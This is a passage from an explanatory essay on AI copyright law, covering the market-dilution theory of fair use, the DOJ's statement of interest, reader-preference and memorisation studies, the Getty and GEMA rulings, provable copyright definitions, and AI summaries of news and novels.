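Two days earlier, Alsup had dismissed a similar argument in one paragraph of the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He assumed that training would cause an explosion of competing works, but likened the authors' complaint to objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well" and said the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors against competition.

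Chhabria called the analogy inapt because a child who learns from Pike's books can't produce countless competing books. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* likewise points to the speed and scale of generative AI. Scale explains why the loss could be large, but not why the law should count it as harm. If ten thousand former pupils each wrote a detective story, Pike might lose just as many sales and would have no claim against any of them. Her better answer to Alsup is that the developer copied her books, while the pupils only read them.

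The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed dilution a few weeks before either ruling, while conceding that it was "uncharted territory". The Office relied on section 107, which requires judges to consider the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting the kind of effect. The Office would also count competition from works that imitate an author's style, although it accepts that copyright doesn't protect style as such.

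The Office also described how dilution could work through shared royalty pools. Suppose Pike's novels are in a subscription library that divides $10 million a month among authors according to pages read. Her books account for one page in ten thousand, so she gets $1,000. If machine-written books increase total pages read by 25 per cent, her payment drops to $800, even though her readers have read as much as before.

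The Office's real example is less helpful. In 2024, prosecutors charged a musician with making more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. This took royalties from other musicians, but it did so by faking listens rather than by attracting listeners who preferred the songs.

### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI litigation, asking Judge Stein to reject any argument that training on copyrighted text breaks the law. The United States is not a party to the case, and Stein can ignore the statement. The department said the country needed a strong AI industry for its prosperity and security, and that a restrictive ruling would help foreign rivals.

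The department's legal argument begins with the purpose of the copying. The *New York Times* publishes articles to inform and entertain people, while OpenAI copied them to build a system that learns patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The department called this "transformative—spectacularly so", borrowing Alsup's words. It compared training to Google's copying in *Oracle*, which had also helped people make new things. It thought OpenAI's profits mattered little because the purpose was so different. On the amount taken, it followed Leval's approach in *Google Books* and reasoned that training by itself shows the public none of the copied text.

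The department then treated outputs as a use separate from training. It relied on *Warhol*'s focus on particular uses, and on *Google Books*, where the court considered the search function, the snippets and the libraries' downloads separately. In the department's view, if ChatGPT gives someone a *Times* article, the newspaper may have a claim over that answer, but the answer doesn't affect whether the training was fair. Nor could a "tiny sliver" of such answers justify an order stopping the training.

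The department concluded from this separation that Chhabria's dilution theory was "deeply flawed". It argued that training doesn't replace any sales, because nobody reads the training copies. Outputs can compete with a book, but in the department's view this competition is a legal harm only if the outputs are substantially similar to the book. It said Chhabria had wrongly treated training and output as one continuous use, and had developed his theory without briefing from the parties. It also argued that the Copyright Office's reasoning deserved no deference, and that elected representatives should write any new copyright principles the technology requires.

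The department also argued that even if this competition counts as harm, the benefits of training far outweigh it. *Oracle* allows judges to consider public benefits under the fourth factor. People use language models to write stories, songs and scripts, and the department noted that even *New York Times* writers use them to help plan and edit articles.

This last argument fits badly with the strict separation of training from outputs, because the stories and scripts are outputs too. A judge could consider both their benefits and the sales they take from other writers, or leave out both, but the department can't count the stories and scripts as benefits of training and then exclude the lost sales merely because those come from outputs.

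Matthew Sag agrees with the department about dilution but thinks it separates training and outputs too sharply. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), he imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces stories closely copying their characters, plots and wording. He argues that it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the training. The same would apply to a model trained only on Pike's eight books if it kept retelling them. Sag would judge each use separately but let a developer's conduct with outputs influence the ruling on training.

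One of the department's examples is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department said that by Chhabria's logic, she should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published something. That exaggerates Chhabria's position, since he accepted that the law can tolerate a little competition from works written one at a time, and Didion could hardly have flooded the market. But the example shows how odd it would be to give Hemingway a claim over books that copied none of his expression.

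### Who owns a genre?

Critics say the dilution theory would protect ideas through fair use, although the idea/expression distinction leaves them unprotected. Pike doesn't own the detective story, the fishing port or a dry style of narration, so a human novelist could use all three without owing her anything. Yet under the dilution theory, Pike could defeat the developer's fair use defence because machine-written books that share only those features with hers took her readers. The department quotes the law professor Edward Lee, who argues that a genre is an "uncopyrightable idea".

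*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls the theory of genre-based dilution unconstitutional. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI* describes dilution as a fringe theory under which too much creative work is a bad thing. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a brief in the lyrics case against Anthropic that copyright law doesn't recognise this kind of harm.

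Supporters reply that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying, and that fair use only becomes an issue once someone has copied. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives the example of a thousand people who write romance novels after reading Barbara Cartland. They compete with her but don't infringe, so they don't need a fair use defence. The developer does, because it copied Pike's books. On this view Pike has no control over detective fiction and can object only when someone copies her books to make a machine that writes it.

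That reply is right about ownership, but it doesn't settle which losses count. Google had also copied whole books, but Leval gave no weight to sales lost because a snippet supplied an unprotected date. If a reader wants any mystery about a fishing port and chooses a machine-written one, Pike has similarly lost a sale over an idea she doesn't own.

Chhabria cited *Google Books* for the point that the law may tolerate a small amount of competition. He distinguished the video game cases because Accolade and Connectix had not benefited from the creative expression in the programs they copied, whereas training on good prose makes a language model write better. That difference is real, but Pike does not own the general ability to write good prose. The broad dilution theory is therefore hard to reconcile with *Google Books*, which Stein must follow.

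A narrower version, in which a court counts lost sales only when a developer aims its product at the market for the particular works it copied, would be easier to defend. The Third Circuit took a similar approach four weeks after the department's filing, when it counted ROSS's competition with Westlaw as harm. Similar reasoning would apply to a company that trained a model on Pike's novels and sold it as a source of new Pike mysteries, but not to the developer of a general chatbot that can also write mysteries.

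### Do readers like machine-written fiction?

More courts will soon have to consider evidence on dilution. Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the dilution theory is central to recent suits by publishers against Google and Meta. Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump’s administration just sided with OpenAI* describes a March brief in which music industry groups made a similar argument against Anthropic.

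Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on readers' preferences. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. Each passage had to imitate one of fifty acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie, and follow a detailed description of its content. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and twenty sample passages from each author.

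The researchers also bought the complete works of thirty living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, continuing its training on that author's books alone. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

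This table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's passage. The first row follows from the study's odds ratios, and the second gives the researchers' own estimates.

| Model | Better writing: expert readers | Better writing: general readers | Closer to the author's style: expert readers | Closer to the author's style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions and samples | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
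| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, not including the work of turning the raw text into a coherent novel. At the study's rates, a human writer would have charged $25,000 for the same length. Fine-tuning also made the text harder to identify as machine-written. A leading AI detector caught 97 per cent of the passages from ordinary prompting but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models.

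The researchers conclude that tuning a model on one author's books to produce imitations should not be fair use. Their results support the factual part of that argument, because tuning made the imitations much better and cheap to produce. The results also cast doubt on Chhabria's suggestion that a distinctive author is fairly safe, because if someone can tune a model on Pike's books for less than $100, her distinctive style gives them a reason to copy her.

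The case against general models is weaker. General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, but the experiment doesn't show how much that preference depended on copyrighted training data. These readers also agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict. And imitators wrote the human passages, so the results don't show that anyone would prefer a machine's version of Pike to Pike's own writing.

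The readers also spent no money and did not know that a machine had written some of the passages. A 450-word passage is little evidence of whether a model can hold a mystery's plot together for 300 pages, though newer models than the ones in the study can probably do better. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages blind and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. This suggests that short machine-written passages can appeal to a wide audience, but it doesn't show that people will buy machine-written books.

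Evidence from actual markets is thinner. Meta's expert studied sales after one model's release, which is weak evidence about a flood of machine-written works that might build up over years. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on a large website who worked in the most exposed occupations, such as copy-editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Clients evidently replaced some commissioned work. But a client who needs a product description is easier to satisfy than a reader choosing a novel, and the study doesn't separate the effect of copyrighted training data from that of the technology as a whole.

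New technology can also enlarge a market. Lawfare makes this argument against presuming harm, and the film studios that sued over the Betamax later profited from video recorders. But the studios owned the films people bought on tape. Pike owns nothing in a machine-written mystery, so a larger market would help her only if some of its new readers also bought her books.

### Could developers simply pay?

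Some developers already pay for training data. In early deals cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's report, OpenAI licensed news from the Associated Press and images from Shutterstock, and Getty Images worked with Nvidia and the image company Bria. Each seller in these deals could offer a large collection. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that publishers can also sell access to live or paywalled material whether or not training is fair use.

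Sag argues that such deals can't cover everything a leading model needs. He accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does through ASCAP, an American society that licenses songs for public performance. But training data involves billions of rights, and he says the deals in the news cover only a tiny fraction of that data. He expects a market in concentrated, valuable collections such as Reddit's, but not in the trillions of tokens that make up the rest.

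His argument is stronger for web pages. If an average page has 1,000 tokens, a fifteen-trillion-token training set contains the equivalent of fifteen billion pages. Even if each owner held a hundred of them, the developer would need 150 million agreements. If finding each owner and settling terms cost $20, the developer would spend $3 billion before paying anyone for the text.

Books are more manageable because it is possible to reach their owners, as shown by Anthropic's settlement, in which owners claimed most of the books. But a class action includes every eligible owner who doesn't opt out, while an ordinary licence needs each owner's agreement. Meta found that no organisation could license AI training rights on behalf of book authors as a group, and that publishers who did hold the rights often held them only for certain regions.

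Pike's payment would depend heavily on how the developer valued her books. If it spent $1 billion on its whole training set and paid by the word, she would get about $9 for each 100,000-word novel, or about $73 for all eight. The settlement paid $3,000 a book, as compensation for piracy rather than as a licence fee. At that rate she would get $24,000, which would cover almost five years of the losses imagined earlier, at 2,000 sales a year.

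The U.S. Department of Justice warns that compulsory payment would leave training to the largest technology companies and send most of the money to old media companies with big archives. It takes no position on whether licensing on this scale is feasible. The danger to smaller developers is real, because a start-up can't spend billions on permissions. Whether old media companies would get most of the money depends on how developers divide it, since paying by the word favours large archives and paying by the book does more for novelists. Neither method would prevent dilution, because a developer that had paid Pike could still let its users generate as many fishing-port mysteries as they liked.

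## Does a trained model contain the works it learned from?

A developer that trains a model on Nora Pike's novels has to copy them first, and the finished model may give users some of her text. Pike could also claim that the weights themselves are a copy. If she is right, everyone who downloads a published model makes another copy of her novels, even if the model never outputs any of her text.

A ruling that training is fair use would not settle this claim. Courts excused Google's scans and Accolade's working copies partly because those copies were not released to the public, whereas anyone can download a published model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use what they consider a conservative estimate of one million downloads for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. If its weights contain a novel, those downloads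 could be a million infringing copies. Judges can also order infringing copies destroyed, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. A copyright owner could sue wherever a company offers the model, even if the company trained it in a country that allows training.

US law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. A hard disk that stores a novel qualifies, although it holds only ones and zeros. No US court had decided whether a file of model weights also qualifies when Lemley and Cooper examined the question in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Judges had rejected only the much broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

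### Room for some books but not all

In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said his company had compressed two billion pictures, about 100 terabytes of data, into the image generator Stable Diffusion, a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per picture, about enough for a letter of the alphabet. A file that small cannot hold all its training data, which supports developers who say that a model's weights contain only statistical correlations.

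But one or two bytes is an average. Llama 3.1 70B has seventy billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the first Harry Potter novel is less than half a megabyte of plain text. The model therefore has ample room for a few complete books, even if training discards nearly everything about most others. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, and the scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann added that some parts of it are sharp.

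Researchers say a model has memorised part of a text when training has made one particular continuation far more probable than the alternatives. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a die weighted so that 95 per cent of rolls come up three. Nobody can yet point to the parameters that hold a given passage, so researchers test for memorisation by getting the model to produce the text, which they call extraction.

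Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), doubt that extraction proves anything about the weights. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain, which requires another program to interpret the scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model generates the extracted text itself, without another program.

One way to tell whether a trained model contains a work is to measure how much of the work the user has to supply to get it out. Riehl and Rubin's melody program can print any twelve-note tune in its range, but it doesn't contain a hit song in any useful sense, because the user has to specify which of the 68 billion tunes to print. That takes 36 bits, the same length as the tune itself, so the user has to supply all of it. If someone types a few words and gets back a whole novel, the user has supplied almost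 none of it, and the rest must have come from the model's weights.

### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book. Researchers give the model the first fifty and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next fifty. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each calculated with all the earlier text in place:

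p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability of reproducing a fifty-token passage is the product of fifty numbers below one, so it is usually tiny. Even if every correct token has a probability of 0.9, the model reproduces the passage only about once in 194 attempts. To reproduce it more than half the time, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must exceed 0.5^(1/50), or about 0.986. Ordinary prose is far less predictable than that, so a high probability of reproducing a passage is strong evidence of memorisation.

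Researchers find this probability by running the true passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token, so they don't need to generate thousands of answers.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used in training its Llama models. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing it, then calculated how much of each book the extracted passages covered.

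The table uses stricter thresholds and compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, for whom the lawsuit against Meta is named. The training data for all three models included Books3.

| Model | Book | Share of book covered at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
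| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Models of similar size also differed in how much of the same book they had memorised. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* at the 0.1 per cent threshold was 49 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4 per cent in a DeepSeek model and 6 per cent in one from Alibaba.

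To check for false alarms, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only a few widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

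Fifty tokens are only about 37 words, so full coverage doesn't mean that anyone can generate the whole book. But the researchers did generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the novel's first few words, although their code had to supply chapter headings. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. The same procedure later produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. For *Sandman Slim*, it produced a monologue by Kadrey's hero that was different from the book's.

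Lemley has represented AI developers in court, including Meta, so the *Harry Potter* result is hard to dismiss as advocacy for authors. It is consistent with the finding in *Kadrey* that Llama never produced more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book, because Llama had memorised little of most of those books, as with *Sandman Slim*. One exception is *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised in short pieces.

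Longer prompts can reveal more of a book. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers supplied 800 tokens instead of 50 before each passage. This is good evidence about what the weights contain, but it does little to show harm to Morrison's sales, since anyone who can supply 800 tokens at a time probably has the book already.

These differences make class actions over weights difficult. Anthropic had taken every book in the *Bartz* class from the same pirate libraries, but an author who claims that a model contains a book has to prove it for that book and that model. Whether a memorised copy infringes also depends on the date and the country. *The Great Gatsby* has been in the American public domain since 2021, so a memorised copy does not infringe there. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is out of copyright in Britain but protected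 in the United States through 2044.

### Counting near misses

Infringement doesn't require an exact copy, so a test that accepts only exact matches underestimates copying. In one example, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word. Counting two slightly altered versions as well raises the chance to 35.8 per cent.

Adding up the probabilities of all such variants is difficult, because there are more than a trillion ways to change one or two tokens in a fifty-token passage. Researchers could generate answers repeatedly and count the near matches, but a reliable estimate for a rarely produced passage can take about 100,000 attempts. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) follow only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities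 of those that are close to the original. This takes about as much computation as twenty attempts and gives a minimum for the true probability.

This method raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. For some passages, the measured risk of extraction rose from zero to more than 85 per cent. Older estimates that relied on exact matches were therefore probably too low, though the new method still left more than 97 per cent of the passages unextracted.

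### London: the model is not an infringing copy

Courts in London and Munich ruled on trained models within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because the training took place outside Britain, but it kept a claim over the model itself. British law forbids people to import or sell an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

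Justice Joanna Smith dismissed that claim in the High Court on 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*. She accepted that an intangible file can be an article, but held that an infringing copy must reproduce the work, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Stability had copied Getty's pictures while making the model, but that did not make the model an infringing copy. IRIS Merlin, a Council of Europe legal database, quotes her finding that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy".

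The quotation doesn't settle how image models work, because Getty had never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. The judge therefore didn't have to weigh evidence of memorisation, though some existed. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion, after testing 350,000 that appeared many times in its data. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reads the ruling as specific to its facts, so another model could still be an infringing copy.

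IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Smith let Getty appeal on this point. The appeal judges will have to decide whether an infringing copy must store the work. If they decide that it need not, a model trained abroad could infringe in Britain without containing any pictures, and the measurements of memorisation would hardly matter there. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* said in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

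### Munich: memorised lyrics are a reproduction

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had given users the lyrics of well-known German songs without deceptive prompting. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it didn't need to know in detail how memorisation works.

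The law firm CMS explains that storing the lyrics only as probabilities spread across many parameters did not excuse OpenAI, because the models could still produce them in recognisable form. The court found one reproduction inside the model and another in the answer to the user, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

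The court was right to disregard the format. A compressed photograph is also stored as numbers that software turns back into an imperfect picture, and lawyers still call it a copy. But the software rebuilds the same picture every time, whereas a model may produce a passage in one answer and something else in the next. Lyrics that a model produces on a simple request are an easy case, but the ruling gives little guidance on a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts.

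The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they started from different facts. Smith accepted that the weights stored no pictures, while the Munich judges had seen ChatGPT's answers, which showed that the weights stored lyrics. Under Smith's definition, Llama 3.1 70B could well be an infringing copy of *Harry Potter*. GEMA could hardly have won if ChatGPT had been unable to repeat the lyrics.

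OpenAI has appealed, stressing the consequences for Germany and the EU if its models count as copies (Preiss and Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court largely ruled for GEMA against the song generator Suno. That case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", and the ruling is not final either, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). The German judges may refer the OpenAI case to the EU's Court of Justice, where an Advocate General, who advises the court, has already given a view on trained models.

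### What American judges may do

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide this book by book, and to find a copy in the weights only where people can easily extract the text. The same file would then be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. They find this unsatisfying as policy. Strangely, a better extraction method could make a lawful file infringing without any change to the file.

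The alternatives are worse, though. Treating every model as a copy of everything in its training data would mean ignoring the large differences that researchers have measured. If only readable text counted as a copy, a company could avoid copyright by choosing an unusual file format.

A developer could still argue that the copy inside the model is fair use. Cooper and colleagues find this argument strong when the model produces only non-infringing text, and less certain when the company sells or releases the model itself. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, though there is at least one: a company can replace a model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies. On the other hand, outsiders could test Llama this thoroughly only because Meta had published its weights.

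### A mathematical definition of not copying

Some computer scientists have tried to define a model that doesn't copy, instead of measuring how much existing models do. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built their definition on the legal tests of access and substantial similarity. They compare the real model with a "safe" model that its developer trained without access to the work. The real model is near access-free if, for every protected work and every possible answer,

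p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the real model answers the prompt x with the text y, and safe(y|x) is the same probability for the safe model. If k is 0, the real model is no more likely than the safe one to produce any given text, and each increase of 1 in k doubles the upper limit on p(y|x). Like the imagined poet in Hand's Keats example, the safe model should match a protected work only by chance, and the real model may do so only a little more often.

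Suppose one of Pike's sentences is twenty tokens long, and a model trained without her books gives each correct token a probability of 1/4. The whole sentence then has a probability of (1/4)^20, or 2^−40, which is about one in a trillion. If k is 5, the definition allows the real model to produce the sentence with a probability of at most 2^−35, or about one in 34 billion. If k is 40, the limit is 1, so the model could produce the sentence every time and still stay within it.

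A developer can build such a model by dividing the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and training a separate model on each half. For every possible answer, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. Suppose the model trained on Pike's books gives her sentence a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.0001. If the lower probabilities for all answers add up to 0.1, scaling multiplies each by ten, so the 0.0001 for Pike's sentence becomes 0.001. The combined model therefore produces the sentence once in a thousand times, compared with nine times in ten for the model trained on her books.

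But the definition limits only what the system produces. One of the two models has a 90 per cent chance of producing Pike's sentence when run alone, so a court that followed the Munich ruling could still find a copy in its weights.

*Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren et al., 2023) argues that definitions like near access-freeness don't match what copyright protects. They restrict almost any influence a work has on the output, including that of its ideas. Suppose Selden's book were the only training text that explained his bookkeeping system. A model trained without it would almost never describe the system, so a near access-free model could hardly describe it either, although *Baker v. Selden* left the system open to everyone. The definition can also be too lax. If reviews and fan sites quote a passage from a novel, a model trained without the novel may still reproduce the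 passage, so the definition may allow a near access-free model to reproduce it too.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition limits each answer separately, but not several answers taken together. In the example above, setting k at 5 protects a twenty-token sentence well, but for a one-token answer the limit is 2^5 × 1/4 = 8, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a single prompt can produce a verbatim copy if it draws on a work's ideas, which anyone may use.

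Cohen instead imagines the same user in a clean room, where the model has had no access to the work, much as Altai's second team of programmers had never seen Adapter. If the user would be unlikely to copy the work there, the real model must also make copying unlikely. This protects innocent users better. But Cohen's way of guaranteeing this requires that no single training item affect the model much, and that no protected expression appear in more than one item. Web pages often quote one another, so few large datasets could meet the second condition.

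### Output filters and deduplication

Most developers rely on simpler measures. An output filter checks a model's answer for protected text before the user receives it, and Anthropic's filter helped it in *Bartz*. But the filter is separate from the model and leaves its weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. A filter that looks for exact matches misses close paraphrases, while a stricter one may block a quotation that a reviewer is entitled to use. Lemley and Cooper also note research showing that people can bypass the safeguards on several commercial products.

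Engineers deduplicate training data by removing repeated text before training. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, so deduplication reduces memorised text in the weights as well as in the answers. It works best on identical files, but famous passages also appear in thousands of otherwise different essays and reviews. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same widely quoted passages of *Beloved*. A developer who removed every quotation would have to discard much of the criticism that fair use exists to protect.

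Neither measure removes a work from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged this difficulty but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. It suggests filters, licences or retraining. A filter would leave in place the copy that the court found in the weights. A licence would make that copy lawful, and retraining without the lyrics could remove it, though this would be very expensive for a large model. Even then, the developer would find it hard to prove that the lyrics were gone, because a better extraction method might recover them where earlier attempts had failed.

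## What happens when restating a work costs almost nothing?

A filter can stop a model from repeating an article or a novel word for word, but the model can still restate the material in new sentences. Copyright has always let rivals restate ideas and facts, but doing so took time and skill, which gave the first author a head start. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, argues that the idea/expression distinction worked well because expression was the hard part of creating something.

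The head start matters most in news. Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation online, and the number of interested people who have yet to read it halves every three hours. If a rival reporter takes two hours to rewrite the story, about 37 per cent of those people will have read the original before the rewrite appears. If a program rewrites it in one minute, only about 0.4 per cent will have. If both rewrites take only facts, neither infringes.

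American law once partly protected this head start. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking the Associated Press's fresh stories and selling them to rival newspapers. Little of that rule survives. In 2011 the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply it to a website that quickly reported investment banks' stock recommendations. Publishers who object to machine-written summaries have therefore had to argue that the summaries copy expression.

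### Summaries of news and novels

Suppose a Maine newspaper reports a scandal at the harbour, and two programs summarise it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| The newspaper | For eleven years Dale Crewe counted the harbour's money the way he counted lobsters, by eye. On Tuesday the auditors used a calculator, and $212,000 was missing. |
| First summary | Auditors reported on Tuesday that $212,000 was missing from the harbour's accounts, which Dale Crewe had kept for eleven years. |
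| Second summary | Dale Crewe spent eleven years tallying the harbour's funds as he tallied lobsters, by sight. On Tuesday auditors got out a calculator and found $212,000 gone. |

The first summary takes only facts. The second changes many of the words but keeps the joke and the order in which the reporter told the story. Two sentences might be too little to infringe, but a whole article rewritten this way could. In 1999 the New York appeals court held that 20 of 22 rough English versions of Japanese business articles infringed.

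Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, the *Guardian* and the *Atlantic*, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025 (Tobitt, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, 2025). According to the law firm Stracher Law, they allege that Cohere's Command models produce "substitutive summaries" that follow the structure, narrative flow and expressive choices of their articles. Cohere argued that many of the summaries put abstracted facts into new sentences, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). On 13 November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim. Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025) explains that she treated infringement as a question of fact, so the publishers still have to prove it.

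That April, Judge Stein had dismissed a claim over news summaries in the OpenAI litigation. Those summaries differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure, so the two decisions are compatible. A case before the EU's Court of Justice also concerns chatbot answers based on news.

Summaries of novels are riskier because the author invented the events. In 1998 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The court rejected the publisher's argument that it had copied only facts about the show, because the show's writers had invented those facts. Five years earlier the same court had ruled against a guide to *Twin Peaks* that retold eight episodes in detail.

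In October 2025 Judge Stein let authors proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. He relied on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a new sequel, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). Stein applied New York's "more discerning observer" test, under which the court sets aside the unprotected elements and asks whether the rest is substantially similar. He decided a reasonable jury could find the summary similar in setting, plot and characters.

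IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) also quotes his view that the summary conveys the novel's "overall tone and feel". That is a weaker reason than the copied plot, since a short summary can hardly feel like a novel of several hundred pages. On the scale from Shakespeare's exact words to the theme of *Romeo and Juliet*, a full summary of Martin's novel falls somewhere between the detailed plot, which copyright probably covers, and the outline, which it probably doesn't.

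Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* mocks Stein's ruling and repeats Matthew Sag's more serious warning that it could make much of Wikipedia infringing. The warning is partly right. If a plot summary can be substantially similar to a novel, Wikipedia's editors have to rely on fair use. Their defence should be good, because an encyclopedia entry informs people about a novel without replacing it. But fair use is expensive to prove, and until now most people who summarised a novel had no reason to think they needed it. The ruling only let the claim go forward, and Stein has yet to decide whether the summaries in the case infringe or whether fair use excuses them.

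These rulings give owners of fiction a stronger claim than news publishers, who probably lose more to summaries. A summary will satisfy many people who want to know what happened at the harbour, but few who want to read *A Game of Thrones*. A news publisher can lose most of its readers to a summary that copies none of its expression.

### How a clean room works

Software companies have long had a procedure for restating a rival's program lawfully. In the early 1980s, companies that wanted to make computers compatible with IBM's needed their own version of the code that starts the machine. They used clean-room development, which works as follows:

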